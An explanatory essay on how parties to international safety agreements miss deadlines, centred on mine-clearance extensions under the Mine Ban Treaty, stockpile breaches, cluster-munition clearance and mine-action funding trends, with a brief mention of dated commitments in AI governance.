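# Missed Deadlines and Falling Funding in International Safety Agreements, and What They Imply for AI

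## What a fixed date in an agreement does, and how to measure delay

In an international safety agreement, states and sometimes companies promise to reduce a danger, such as by destroying a class of weapons, clearing mined land, ending production of a harmful chemical or preparing for epidemics. Many agreements set a deadline for finishing the work, and parties often miss it. In many cases the agreement survives, the parties settle on a later date, and the work continues after funding has fallen or donors have moved their money elsewhere.

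Artificial intelligence (AI) governance now includes fixed dates. The European Union's AI Act sets when its duties begin to apply, companies at the international AI summits promised to publish safety policies by a stated time, and diplomats discussing autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action) have been working towards a target date of 2026. Because these dates have only a few years of history, most of the evidence on what happens to dated promises comes from agreements on landmines, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, which go back decades.

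### Why negotiators write dates into agreements

One reason for a treaty to set a date, rather than oblige its parties to act "as soon as possible", is that a date makes officials plan. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), an article by two American lawyers on why states keep or break treaties, starts from the observation that governments have little time for making decisions. Once a treaty is in force, following it takes less effort than reconsidering its merits every year, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade others in the ministry. With a date, officials can work backwards to decide, for example, how many crews they need by the third year and how much to budget for the fifth.

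Dates also make failure easier to see, because much other treaty language leaves room for argument. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars along the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and claimed for years that it was for tracking objects in space before admitting the breach. A calendar date leaves less to argue about, though parties can still dispute what counts as "destroyed" or "cleared".

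A fixed date also lets each party know when to expect the others to act. Chayes and Chayes note that American defence officials defended arms treaties before Congress partly by arguing that military planners needed the predictability. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union spread its cuts over seven years, in phases of three, two and two years, so neither side had to disarm on trust and wait until the end to learn what the other had done.

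However, a deadline also lets a party leave the work unfinished until that date without being in breach. Drafters who expect the work to take years will set the date years ahead, and drafters who want reluctant states to sign may set it much later than the work requires.

### Three kinds of date

Dates in this field differ in legal force. An *implementation deadline* is the date by which a *state party*, meaning a state legally bound by a treaty already in force, must finish what the treaty requires. The Mine Ban Treaty, for example, gives each state party ten years to clear its mined land. Some treaties have an *extension clause*, which lets a party request or receive a later date without being in breach.

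A *negotiating deadline* is the date by which states say they will agree on a new text, like the 2026 target in the talks on autonomous weapons. If they miss it, they have not broken a treaty, because it does not exist yet.

An *aspirational target* is a date that a conference or campaign declares without creating a legal duty. In 1988 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The virus was still spreading in 2000, but no government had broken a legal duty. Such a target can still help raise money and embarrass governments, but missing it is weak evidence about whether states honour binding obligations.

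### The slippage ratio

Delay in years is a poor basis for comparison when one agreement allows two years and another fifteen. The *slippage ratio* corrects for this:

slippage ratio = (time from entry into force to completion) ÷ (time first allowed)

Suppose a treaty enters into force for a country in 2000 and gives it ten years to finish a task. If the country finishes in 2025, its ratio of time taken to time allowed is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5. A country that finishes exactly on time has a ratio of 1.

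If the work is unfinished, the calculation uses the completion date that the country now promises, and the result is provisional. If our invented country had obtained a first extension to 2015, its ratio at that point would have been 1.5. A second extension, to 2025, would have raised it to 2.5. The denominator stays at ten because a country that obtains every extension it requests is never in breach, and a measure based on the current legal deadline would count it as punctual.

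The ratio does not measure partial completion, which matters to people living beside minefields. Suppose two countries each have 100 square kilometres of mined land and a ratio of 2.5. Country A clears 95 square kilometres by its original ten-year deadline and the last five over the next fifteen years. Country B clears nothing until the final months of the same 25-year period. Multiplying the land still mined after the original deadline by the years it stayed mined gives at most 75 square-kilometre-years of late clearance for country A and nearly 1,500 for country B.

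A good score also means little if negotiators set the date so late, or made the task so easy, that nobody could miss it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give an example from arms control. The SALT II agreement of 1979 between the United States and the Soviet Union required reductions in launchers and bombers, but allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 per cent by 1985. Complying with that part of the agreement is not much of an achievement. Even perfect compliance with a real limit may fail to solve the problem. Chayes and Chayes mention the whaling convention, whose parties fully observed their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

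Very short deadlines distort the ratio in the opposite direction. A party that takes five years over a two-year task also scores 2.5, though it is only three years late, while the country in the first example was fifteen years late. It is safest to read the ratio alongside the delay in years, the share of work complete at the original deadline, and an estimate of what the party would have done without the agreement. The ratio does not apply to negotiating deadlines, because no agreement has entered into force.

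### Who pays, and how a rising total can hide a loss

Clearing land and destroying weapons cost money for as long as the work lasts. In the simplest arrangement, the state pays from its national budget, and the programme competes for money every year with schools, roads and the army.

International bodies rely on other sources of funding. An *assessed contribution* is a payment that members owe under an agreed scale, as with the regular budget of the United Nations. Members can pay late, but they owe the money whether or not the subject is in the news. A *voluntary contribution* is a payment that a donor chooses to make and may stop. Donors often *earmark* their money, which restricts it to a named country or purpose. Some funds hold a *replenishment*, a scheduled round in which donors agree the budget for the next several years. This lets managers plan further ahead than an annual appeal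 does, but later funding depends on the next round.

According to Chayes and Chayes, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals, was the first treaty whose parties committed to giving developing countries significant help with the extra costs of complying.

The total amount of voluntary funding can rise while existing programmes are cut. Suppose donors give $100 million in one year to ten countries, $10 million each. Five years later they give $120 million, but earmark $50 million of it for an eleventh country where a war has just broken out. That leaves $70 million for the original ten, or $7 million each, so each has lost 30 per cent even though the total has risen by 20 per cent. With inflation at 4 per cent a year, that $7 million buys what about $5.75 million would have bought at the start, a real loss of about 42 per cent. The total has also fallen in real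 terms, to just under $99 million.

In this example, every donor could truthfully report an increase in its overall giving, but a clearance team in one of the ten countries would still have to lay people off. The relevant funding measure for any missed deadline is therefore the change in money for that particular task, in constant prices.

### Inability or unwillingness

Scholars have long disagreed about why states fall short of their treaty obligations. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. They assume that states tend to comply, because they consider this assumption more useful to people trying to make treaties work, and they argue that deliberate violation is rare. In their view, states more often fall short because the treaty's language is ambiguous, because they have limited capacity to do what they promised, or because social and economic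 change takes time.

States may miss deadlines because they lack the capacity to meet them. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a duty to do something is harder to meet. By the early 1990s, the Soviet Union had broken up, and it was no longer safe to assume that its successor states had the skills and materials to destroy the weapons covered by START. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully met the duty to report their annual consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. An expert group found that most of those not reporting were developing countries, and that most of these could not report without technical help.

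Compliance in any one year can be misleading when everyone expected a long transition. Chayes and Chayes compare treaty regimes to motorways, where police tolerate average speeds perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. Some lateness is likewise acceptable under a treaty, provided it does not threaten the bargain itself. On this view, the sensible response to a missed date is to find out what went wrong and help fix it, and punishment is seldom worthwhile.

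Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties, but they doubt that this is good news. States choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect to break. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals is playing easier music.

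She needed to control for difficulty. The equivalent for a treaty is its *depth of cooperation*, the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues argue that the incentive to cheat grows with depth. In their model, two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them, and each threatens to suspend cooperation for a time if the other cheats. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Bigger cuts need longer suspensions, and even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how each side values tariffs and the future, but the general result that deeper agreements need stronger penalties carries over to other subjects.

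Oil pollution from tankers is one of the better cases for the help-and-transparency school. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which port inspectors could check. Almost all owners fitted the tanks despite the expense. Inspection was easier, as the school would predict, but ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

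A weakness of the argument is that depth depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. Downs and colleagues call their own estimates crude. START and two other arms treaties of the period brought large cuts with no provision for enforcement, but they question whether these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system that built the weapons no longer existed. That may be right, but a critic could fairly say that it makes the theory hard to refute. Downs and colleagues also grant that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

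The two positions lead to opposite advice about a request for more time. If the country cannot finish, the other parties should grant the extension and send money and expertise. If it could finish but gains by waiting, an extension without a penalty turns a demanding promise into an easy one, and other parties will notice. The paperwork may look identical in both cases, so it helps to know whether the late countries are poor ones with a heavy burden or capable ones with a reason to delay.

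### The attention cycle

Neither position has much to say about why a cause that governments were eager to fund at the signing ceremony struggles for money fifteen years later. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, who is not the Downs of the compliance dispute, offered an explanation that people have since borrowed for many other subjects. Writing about domestic problems in the United States, he described an *attention cycle*, a rise and fall of public interest that does not depend on whether anyone has solved the problem. It has five stages:

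1. **Pre-problem.** The harm exists and may already alarm specialists, but the public takes little notice. Conditions are often worse now than they will be when interest arrives.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event brings the problem to public notice, and people are confident that society can deal with it soon.
3. **Realizing the cost.** It becomes clear that a solution needs a great deal of money and sacrifices from people who benefit from the present arrangement.
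4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people lose heart, some feel threatened and others are bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue drifts into a long twilight with occasional revivals of interest. Organisations and programmes from the years of enthusiasm mostly survive.

Downs was not writing about treaties, but if his account holds for them, we should expect negotiators to choose dates during the second stage, when optimism is highest, and those dates to fall due in the fourth or fifth.

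He did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. The problems likely to do so harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or some powerful group, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. For a voter in a donor state, unexploded mines in a distant country fit the first condition very well but the second badly, since hardly anyone profits from leaving a minefield uncleared.

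*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) observed that Downs had relied on his own perception rather than measurement. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards, which supports Downs's remark that institutions outlast the enthusiasm that produced them.

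But an office can survive on a fraction of the money its task requires. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the American "War on Poverty". It still existed when he wrote, but had far less funding than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively. Peters and Hogwood chose not to measure attention by budgets, because spending also changes through inertia, for instance when more people qualify for a benefit. We therefore cannot tell from their count whether a fall in attention causes a fall in money.

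## Mine clearance deadlines under the Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids states to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes close. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, and 162 states now belong to it. Article 4 gives each member four years to destroy its stockpiled mines, and Article 5 gives it ten years to clear the mines in its ground. Most states with stockpiles have destroyed them, but clearance has been much slower. Zimbabwe, one of the first members, has asked to extend its clearance deadline to the end of 2030.

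### How a state gets more time

The ten years start when the treaty enters into force for each state, so deadlines differ. The first members had until March 2009, while Lebanon, for which the treaty entered into force in November 2026, has until November 2036. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Article 5* page, a state must finish "as soon as possible" and within ten years, but a state that doubts it can do so may request an extension of up to ten years. It can ask again when the extension runs out, and the treaty doesn't limit how often. Zimbabwe has had five extensions and asked for a sixth in 2025.

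A request to extend a deadline takes most of a year. The first contact may come from the Committee on Article 5 Implementation, a small group of states parties that follows clearance on behalf of the others. In January 2025, the committee wrote to Croatia, Ecuador and Oman to ask whether they would meet their deadlines, according to a committee report from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). Croatia replied that it was on track, and Oman sent in a declaration of completion. Ecuador applied in July for a two-year extension.

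The state's request explains why the state has not finished clearance, how much mined land remains, what it plans to do in each further year and what this will cost. Angola and Colombia, whose deadlines fell on 31 December 2025, submitted theirs in the last days of March. States then report on their progress at an informal meeting in Geneva in June. The committee analyses each request, and states often revise their plans before the decision. Cambodia sent a new version at the end of September, and Tajikistan supplied more information in mid-October.

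The states parties decide together on extension requests, either at their annual meeting or at the review conference that replaces it every fifth year. At the December 2025 meeting, delegations had an informal session on the requests and the committee's analysis, for which the British demining charity Mines Advisory Group prepared a statement (MAG, 2025). The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention brochure for that meeting lists formal consideration of the requests as a separate plenary item.

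Most extension requests are weakest on funding. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by a coalition of non-governmental organisations, covers the 13 states that had requested extensions by October 2025. According to the report, all but Argentina attached a multi-year budget and work plan, but none gave enough detail about how much funding it had secured, how much more it needed and how it would raise it.

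Under a separate rule, states that find mines after their deadline must tell the other parties promptly, clear the mines as soon as possible and request a new deadline if they cannot finish before the next formal meeting. Niger declared in 2008 that it had no suspected mined land, reported some in 2012 and asked for its first extension in July 2013, nearly four years after its deadline. Burkina Faso also declared itself free of mines in 2008. It reported improvised mines in 2024 and applied in 2025 to extend its deadline, which had expired in 2009.

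### What counts as progress

States measure progress by *land release*, which means declaring suspected land safe. Crews can release land by removing every mine. They can also do a technical survey, which tests the ground with detectors or machines to narrow the area that needs clearing. A non-technical survey uses records, interviews and site visits, and may show that suspected land never held mines.

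These methods make yearly totals hard to interpret. States parties with clearance deadlines released 1,114.82 square kilometres in 2024, up from 693.91 in 2023, but Ethiopia accounts for all of the rise. It removed almost 600 square kilometres from its list after cleaning up a database and checking sites on the ground. Without Ethiopia, which reported nothing for 2023, the total would have fallen by about a quarter. Where states broke down their figures by method, crews physically cleared 168 square kilometres, about 15 per cent of the land released.

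When a survey removes land from the map of suspected minefields, farmers can work it again and crews do not waste years searching empty fields. But the amount of land removed this way is a poor guide to how fast a state will clear the ground that does contain mines, which tends to determine whether it meets its deadline.

### How many states are late

In October 2025, 32 states parties still had clearance deadlines to meet. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines judged a state to be behind if it would miss its current deadline at the pace of 2024. The groups were as follows (Burkina Faso, with its long-expired deadline, is not among the 32):

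| Standing in October 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| On target (4) | Afghanistan, Croatia, Serbia, Yemen |
| Behind target (6) | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Mauritania, Peru, Sri Lanka, Thailand |
| Had asked for more time, or said they would (13) | Angola, Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Sudan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Zimbabwe |
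| Progress uncertain (9) | Chad, Cyprus, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Niger, Palestine, Somalia, Sudan, Ukraine |

Only Palestine and Sri Lanka were still working towards their first deadline, 1 June 2028 for both, and Sri Lanka was already behind. Twenty-six of the 32 states had been at work for 20 years or more.

"On target" here means on target for the current deadline, after all extensions. Yemen's original deadline was March 2009, and its current one is March 2028. If it finishes then, a ten-year task will have taken 29 years, a slippage ratio of 2.9. The same ratio is 2.7 for Afghanistan and Croatia and 2.3 for Serbia.

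A list of states still clearing mines leaves out those that have finished, many of them on time. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention page gives completion dates for the first 31 states to finish. Eighteen finished before their first deadline, some by several years. Oman finished one day late, and the other 12 also finished after their first deadlines. The 18 early finishers are less than a third of the 63 states that have reported mined land at some time.

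In March 2026 Croatia became the 32nd state to complete mine clearance, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which helped write *Landmine Monitor 2026*. But states declared less land safe in 2025 than in 2024, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), which draws on the Monitor.

Physical clearance has also slowed, according to figures from Mine Action Review, a separate monitoring project. Crews worldwide cleared 175.39 square kilometres in 2024, 26 per cent less than in the record year of 2023, according to MAG's *2025 clearing the mines report out now* (2025). In 2025 they cleared 162.88 square kilometres, a further drop of about 7 per cent. Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq did 81 per cent of that work, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Croatia has now finished, so it will contribute little to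 the total from 2026.

### Four late clearances and a new one

Cambodia has one of the larger clearance tasks. The treaty entered into force there on 1 January 2000, which gave it until January 2010 to clear its mined areas. It received a ten-year extension to 2020, then a six-year extension to the end of 2025. In November 2021 its government again said it would meet the 2025 deadline, and in May 2023 it submitted a revised plan to release 345.3 square kilometres that year and 168 square kilometres in each of the next two years.

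In 2023 Cambodia released 328 square kilometres, about 95 per cent of its plan for the year, but in 2024 it released only 100, about 60 per cent of the plan for that year. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines attributes the shortfall to the discovery of previously unknown mined areas, which also added to the amount left to clear. So Cambodia asked for five more years. AKP, the national news agency, reported in *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025) that the states parties unanimously agreed in December 2025 to extend the deadline to 31 December 2030. Cambodia's slippage ratio was 2.0 after the first extension and 2.6 after the second. If it finishes on the new date, it will have taken 31 years, and the ratio will be 3.1.

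The new plan looks feasible. It provides for the release of 130 square kilometres in 2026 and 78.5 in each of the following four years, a total of 444, or about 89 a year. Cambodia released more than that average even in 2024, a poor year. But its earlier plan also began well, before crews found more mined land. A work plan cannot prevent new mine use either. Human Rights Watch lists the border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand among those in which the use of antipersonnel mines has grown, although The National notes that the reports from that border were still unconfirmed.

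The Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, has very little mined land left but is making very slow progress. Less than half a square kilometre remains. It released 0.02 square kilometres in 2023 and 0.1 in 2024. In June 2025 it submitted its fifth extension request, for three more years, citing a fall in donor money, newly discovered mined areas and other humanitarian emergencies. Even with the extra time, it will have to work faster than in 2024 to finish. Ecuador, which released 0.01 square kilometres in each of those two years, is also on its fifth request.

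A large country can need years to clear hundreds of square kilometres even with its best effort, but size cannot explain why half a square kilometre is taking so long. The remaining ground may be difficult, and a programme needs trained crews, vehicles and an office however little land is left. A state with other emergencies can also repeatedly postpone a small task without much protest, because few people live near the mined land.

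The United Kingdom was also late, and its delay is harder to attribute to a lack of money. It was responsible for mines in the Falkland Islands, which it controls and Argentina claims, and its first deadline was March 2009. It obtained extensions to March 2024 and declared the work complete on 14 November 2020, more than three years before the extended deadline but nearly twelve years after the original one. Whatever the difficulties of the terrain, a state of that size could have paid for more crews sooner. Downs and colleagues would recognise the pattern of a capable state taking more time when delay carries no penalty.

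Clearance declared complete can still miss mines. Three antipersonnel mines turned up in November 2023 beside an already cleared beach in the Falkland Islands, and several weeks of further searching found no others. Argentina has never acknowledged that the islands are clear and has asked for a fourth extension, to March 2029. This gives it a slippage ratio of 2.9 for land that it does not control and that Britain says no longer needs clearing. Cyprus has had five three-year extensions, although it says that no mined land remains under its control and that the minefields lie in the Turkish-controlled north and the buffer zone. Some of the lateness in the treaty's records therefore reflects diplomatic disputes that the state concerned cannot resolve by demining.

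Croatia was heavily mined but finished clearing its land. It missed its first deadline of March 2009 and received a ten-year extension, then another of seven years. It released 47 square kilometres of land in 2023 and 52 in 2024, which left 59 at the start of 2025. At that pace, the rest would take a little over a year, about as long as Croatia had left. It declared completion in the month its deadline expired.

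The four cases side by side:

| State | First deadline | Finished, or date now sought or promised | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | March 2009 | November 2020 (finished) | 2.2 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | November 2012 | December 2028 (sought) | 2.6 |
| Croatia | March 2009 | March 2026 (finished) | 2.7 |
| Cambodia | January 2010 | December 2030 (promised) | 3.1 |

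Croatia and the Congo have almost the same ratio although their tasks were very different. Croatia released an average of about a seventh of a square kilometre a day in 2024. At that pace, the Congo's remaining land would have taken less than four days if crews and equipment had been in place.

Lebanon is at the start of its ten-year clearance period, and its recent pace is too slow to meet its first deadline. According to Libnanews' *Anti-personnel mines* (2026), which draws on *Landmine Monitor 2026*, Lebanon must release about 0.8 square kilometres a year to finish by 1 November 2036. Its historical average is about 0.6. It released 0.51 in 2024 and 0.22 in 2025, a little over a quarter of the rate it needs.

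The required rate implies that Lebanon has about eight square kilometres left to clear. This would take about 13 years at the historical average rate, for a ratio of about 1.3, or 36 years at the 2025 rate, for a ratio of 3.6. The true figure will depend mostly on the south, where most of the reported mined land lies and where instability and limited access delay the work. The calculation also leaves out any mined areas that survey teams have yet to find, and Cambodia's experience suggests there may be some.

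### Stockpiles: four years and no extensions

By comparison, Article 4 of the same treaty gives a state four years to destroy its stockpile and has no provision for extensions, so a state that misses the deadline is in breach.

Compliance on stockpiles has been very good. According to Human Rights Watch, 157 of the 162 states parties report holding no stockpiled mines, and 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks in violation of the treaty.

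Destroying stockpiles and clearing mines differ in nearly every respect besides the availability of extensions, so the comparison cannot show that states comply because nobody offers them an extension. Stockpiled mines sit in depots that the army controls, and the army knows roughly how many it has. Mines in the ground may lie under forest or across a front line, often without any record of where soldiers put them, and crews must search a great deal of land that contains no mines to find them. We would expect states to finish destroying their stockpiles sooner even if Article 4 had allowed extensions. The figures do show that a short, strict deadline did not stop states from joining the treaty in large numbers.

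The strict deadline for destroying stockpiles seems to have had little effect on the states that missed it. The treaty entered into force for Greece in March 2004 and for Ukraine in June 2006, so their deadlines fell in March 2008 and June 2010. By November 2026 neither had finished, despite the obvious damage to their reputations from being in breach. Greece had taken 5.7 times as long as the treaty allowed and Ukraine 5.1 times. These ratios are high partly because the treaty allows only four years, but Greece is still more than 18 years late and Ukraine more than 16, similar to many of the states that obtained extensions for clearance.

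### The target of a mine-free world by 2025

At their June 2014 review conference in Maputo, the states parties also adopted an aspirational goal of finishing clearance by 2025, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*. They reaffirmed the goal in 2019.

Missing the target would not break the treaty, but the target seems to have influenced the legal deadlines. In the Monitor's table of October 2025, ten states had a current deadline of 31 December 2025. Several had reached that date through extensions of odd lengths: Colombia's last one ran for four years and ten months, Ethiopia's for five years and seven months, and Türkiye's for three years and ten months. Most likely, governments chose these lengths to fit the 2025 goal rather than basing them on how much land they had left to clear.

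In 2025, all ten asked for more time. Six asked for a new deadline of 31 December 2030, which again seems to have been chosen because it is a round date.

The goal was clearly out of reach a year before it was due. At the November 2024 review conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told delegates that the slow pace of clearance and the repeated delays were "a matter of grave concern". MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) reports that five countries completed clearance after 2014. The convention's list of dates also shows five: Mozambique, Algeria, Chile, the United Kingdom and Oman.

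By contrast, 26 states had finished in the treaty's first 15 years, before the Maputo conference. The drop to five in the next 11 years could reflect the fading of interest that Anthony Downs described, but a change in which states remained would explain it equally well. States with a few minefields and no war finished early, so by 2014 those remaining were mostly states with large areas to clear, continuing conflict or weak administrations. Completions would have fallen even if governments and donors had cared exactly as much as before.

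Afghanistan, Iraq, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen all had unfinished clearance, and the common target date of 2025 bore little relation to how fast they could plausibly work. The target would have been more useful if the states parties had set it country by country.

### The same design for cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, some of which fail to go off and remain dangerous for decades. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008 and in force since 2010, copies the Mine Ban Treaty's structure with some changes. States have ten years to clear their land. As under the Mine Ban Treaty, they may request any number of extensions, but each can last at most five years rather than ten. They have eight years to destroy their stockpiles and may ask for more time, which the Mine Ban Treaty does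 not allow.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has a similar procedure for extensions. Its parties have adopted common guidelines for the requests and a common method for analysing them. *Extension requests to be considered at the 13th Meeting of States Parties*, a page for the convention, collects the documents from states with clearance deadlines in 2026. Afghanistan submitted its request in December 2024, with annexes on its standards for clearance and quality control.

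Clearance is also late under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, whose states parties held their third review conference in Laos in September 2026 (Fruet, 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*). Shortly before it opened, MAG's *new reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) relayed Mine Action Review's assessment that no state party was on track to complete clearance by the time of the conference. The conference was not the legal deadline for every state, so not all of them were necessarily in breach, but this is a poor result 16 years after the convention entered into force.

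Mine Action Review thought nine states could finish by 2031 with enough money and equipment. Most, such as Chad, Somalia and South Sudan, are poor or at war. But Germany and Chile are on the list too, so, as with the Falklands, some of the unfinished work is in states that can afford it. Halving the longest permitted extension does not seem to have changed the outcome much, though each state now has to justify its delay sooner.

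### Are extensions useful, or only routine?

Supporters of the system argue that extensions keep states that are behind schedule engaged with the treaty. To obtain one, a government has to survey the remaining mined areas, write a clearance plan, estimate its cost and answer questions from the committee. MAG praised the 14 states that had submitted requests for the December 2025 meeting and said that preparing a request takes technical work and political commitment, often under severe constraints. Refusing a request would put the state in breach without clearing any mines.

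A short extension can also give a country time to gather information. Afghanistan asked for two years in 2022 because it was unclear how demining there would develop, and then used what it had learned to request five more. The Monitor now rates it as on target if it maintains its pace. Burkina Faso wants its extension partly to find out how much land the improvised mines affect.

The best evidence for the defence is that some states take extended deadlines seriously. The convention's list gives both an extended deadline and a completion date for ten of the states that have finished clearance. Seven finished on or before the extended deadline: Algeria, Chile, the Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Jordan, the United Kingdom and Venezuela. Mozambique, Nicaragua and Uganda overran theirs by less than nine months. Croatia has since met its extended deadline too, bringing the total to eight out of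 eleven.

A fair test must also include the states that have not finished clearance. The Monitor's table of these states lists 92 extensions across 30 states, or about three each. Chad, Cyprus, Eritrea, Niger and Zimbabwe have each had five. A few extensions were stopgaps of two or three months, but many ran for five years or longer.

The charge that extensions have become routine rests partly on such numbers and partly on how states carry out the plans they submit. Angola consistently released less land each year than it had planned for 2019 to 2025, and in 2024 the area dropped from 10.6 square kilometres to 5.55. Angola then asked for five more years, and it will have to release land faster to meet even that deadline. Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose deadline is March 2027, released half as much land in 2024 as in 2023 and has already said that it will apply for another extension. Its mine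 action centre has drawn up a plan with possible completion dates of 2031, 2036 and 2043, depending on whether money, staff, equipment and legislation improve. Those dates correspond to slippage ratios of about 3.2 to 4.4.

Senegal, whose deadline was 1 March 2026, applied even later. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), it requested three more years on 3 November 2025, four weeks before the meeting that was to consider the request. That left little time for the committee to examine the plan or for Senegal to improve it.

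Bosnia is arguably being more honest by giving three dates instead of one. A government that gives a range and explains what would move its completion date from 2043 to 2031 tells donors more than one that promises 2030 because its neighbours have. Under the present system, states are asked to give a single date, and a state that guessed too early is treated the same as one that stopped trying.

The procedure treats these two cases the same way. Chayes and Chayes would recommend help for Cambodia, with its newly found minefields, and for the Congo, with its other emergencies. Downs and colleagues would doubt that a lack of help explained the delay in the Falklands. Both would be right about their own examples. The committee could better distinguish a state that has the money but makes no progress from one that has a sound plan but no money if every request had to state how much of the money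 was already in hand. None of the 13 requests that the Monitor examined included this detail.

The next chance to apply such a test was the annual meeting of states parties, due to open in Geneva on 30 November 2026, according to Handicap International's *Landminen-Monitor 2026* (2026).

### Withdrawal and suspension

In 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland became the first states to leave the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that all five border Russia or are near it, and that they cited regional security. They wanted to be able to use mines again. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million, according to The National, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Missed deadlines don't explain these withdrawals, because none of the five appears on the convention's list of 63 states that have reported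 mined land, so none had a clearance deadline.

The treaty permits withdrawal, and delegates at the December 2025 meeting could do little more than express "regret". In *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*, Donmez (2025) reports hearing the word repeatedly.

On 18 July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would suspend the operation of the treaty while its war with Russia lasted. According to UN News (2025), Ukraine argued that a state may suspend certain obligations during an international armed conflict. The other parties rejected this argument at their meeting in December. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that they reaffirmed that the obligations apply at all times, including in war. It also reports that Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia had lodged formal objections. Human Rights Watch finds that Ukraine has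 since acquired, produced and used new antipersonnel mines.

The three states' legal positions differ. Cambodia is almost 17 years past its first deadline, but it accepts that it must clear its land, and its extensions keep it within the rules. Poland has ended its obligations. Ukraine remains bound and is breaking a prohibition that never had a deadline, so no extension clause could have helped.

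The problems overlap in Ukraine, which is late in destroying its stockpile and has until December 2033 to clear its land. Every mine that either army lays adds to the clearance work. The 2033 deadline comes from Ukraine's third extension, which was for ten years, the longest the treaty allows. The Monitor already lists Ukraine's progress as uncertain.

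## Who pays for mine clearance, and how funding has changed

States that ask for more time to clear their mines often say that they lack money. Most of the funding comes from voluntary contributions by foreign governments, which gave $761 million in 2024, 5 per cent less than in 2023. Affected states reported spending another $306 million from their own budgets, bringing the total to $1.07 billion, 4 per cent more than in 2023. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which collects these figures, counts everything donors call "mine action", including teaching people to avoid mines and helping those injured by them. Clearance programmes received three-quarters of the international money.

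### Ten years of funding

The table gives the campaign's figures in millions of US dollars. The columns in 2024 dollars adjust these figures for inflation using the annual average US consumer price index. The campaign gives national spending for 2015 to 2019 only as a five-year total, $472 million.

| Year | International | International, in 2024 dollars | National | National, in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
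| 2015 | 377 | 498 | – | – |
| 2016 | 484 | 633 | – | – |
| 2017 | 696 | 891 | – | – |
| 2018 | 643 | 803 | – | – |
| 2019 | 561 | 689 | – | – |
| 2020 | 565 | 685 | 91 | 111 |
| 2021 | 544 | 629 | 77 | 89 |
| 2022 | 798 | 856 | 115 | 123 |
| 2023 | 798 | 822 | 227 | 234 |
| 2024 | 761 | 761 | 306 | 306 |

Before adjusting for inflation, international funding was higher in 2022 than in any other year since the campaign began reporting in 1999. After adjustment, the peak was in 2017, and funding in 2024 was about 15 per cent below it. But funding in 2024 was more than 50 per cent above its 2015 level, so whether it has fallen depends on the starting year. The adjustment uses American prices, which are only a rough guide to what a dollar buys when it pays a deminer's wages in Cambodia. These totals do not show the long decline that Anthony Downs's attention cycle would lead us to expect after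 the enthusiasm of 1997.

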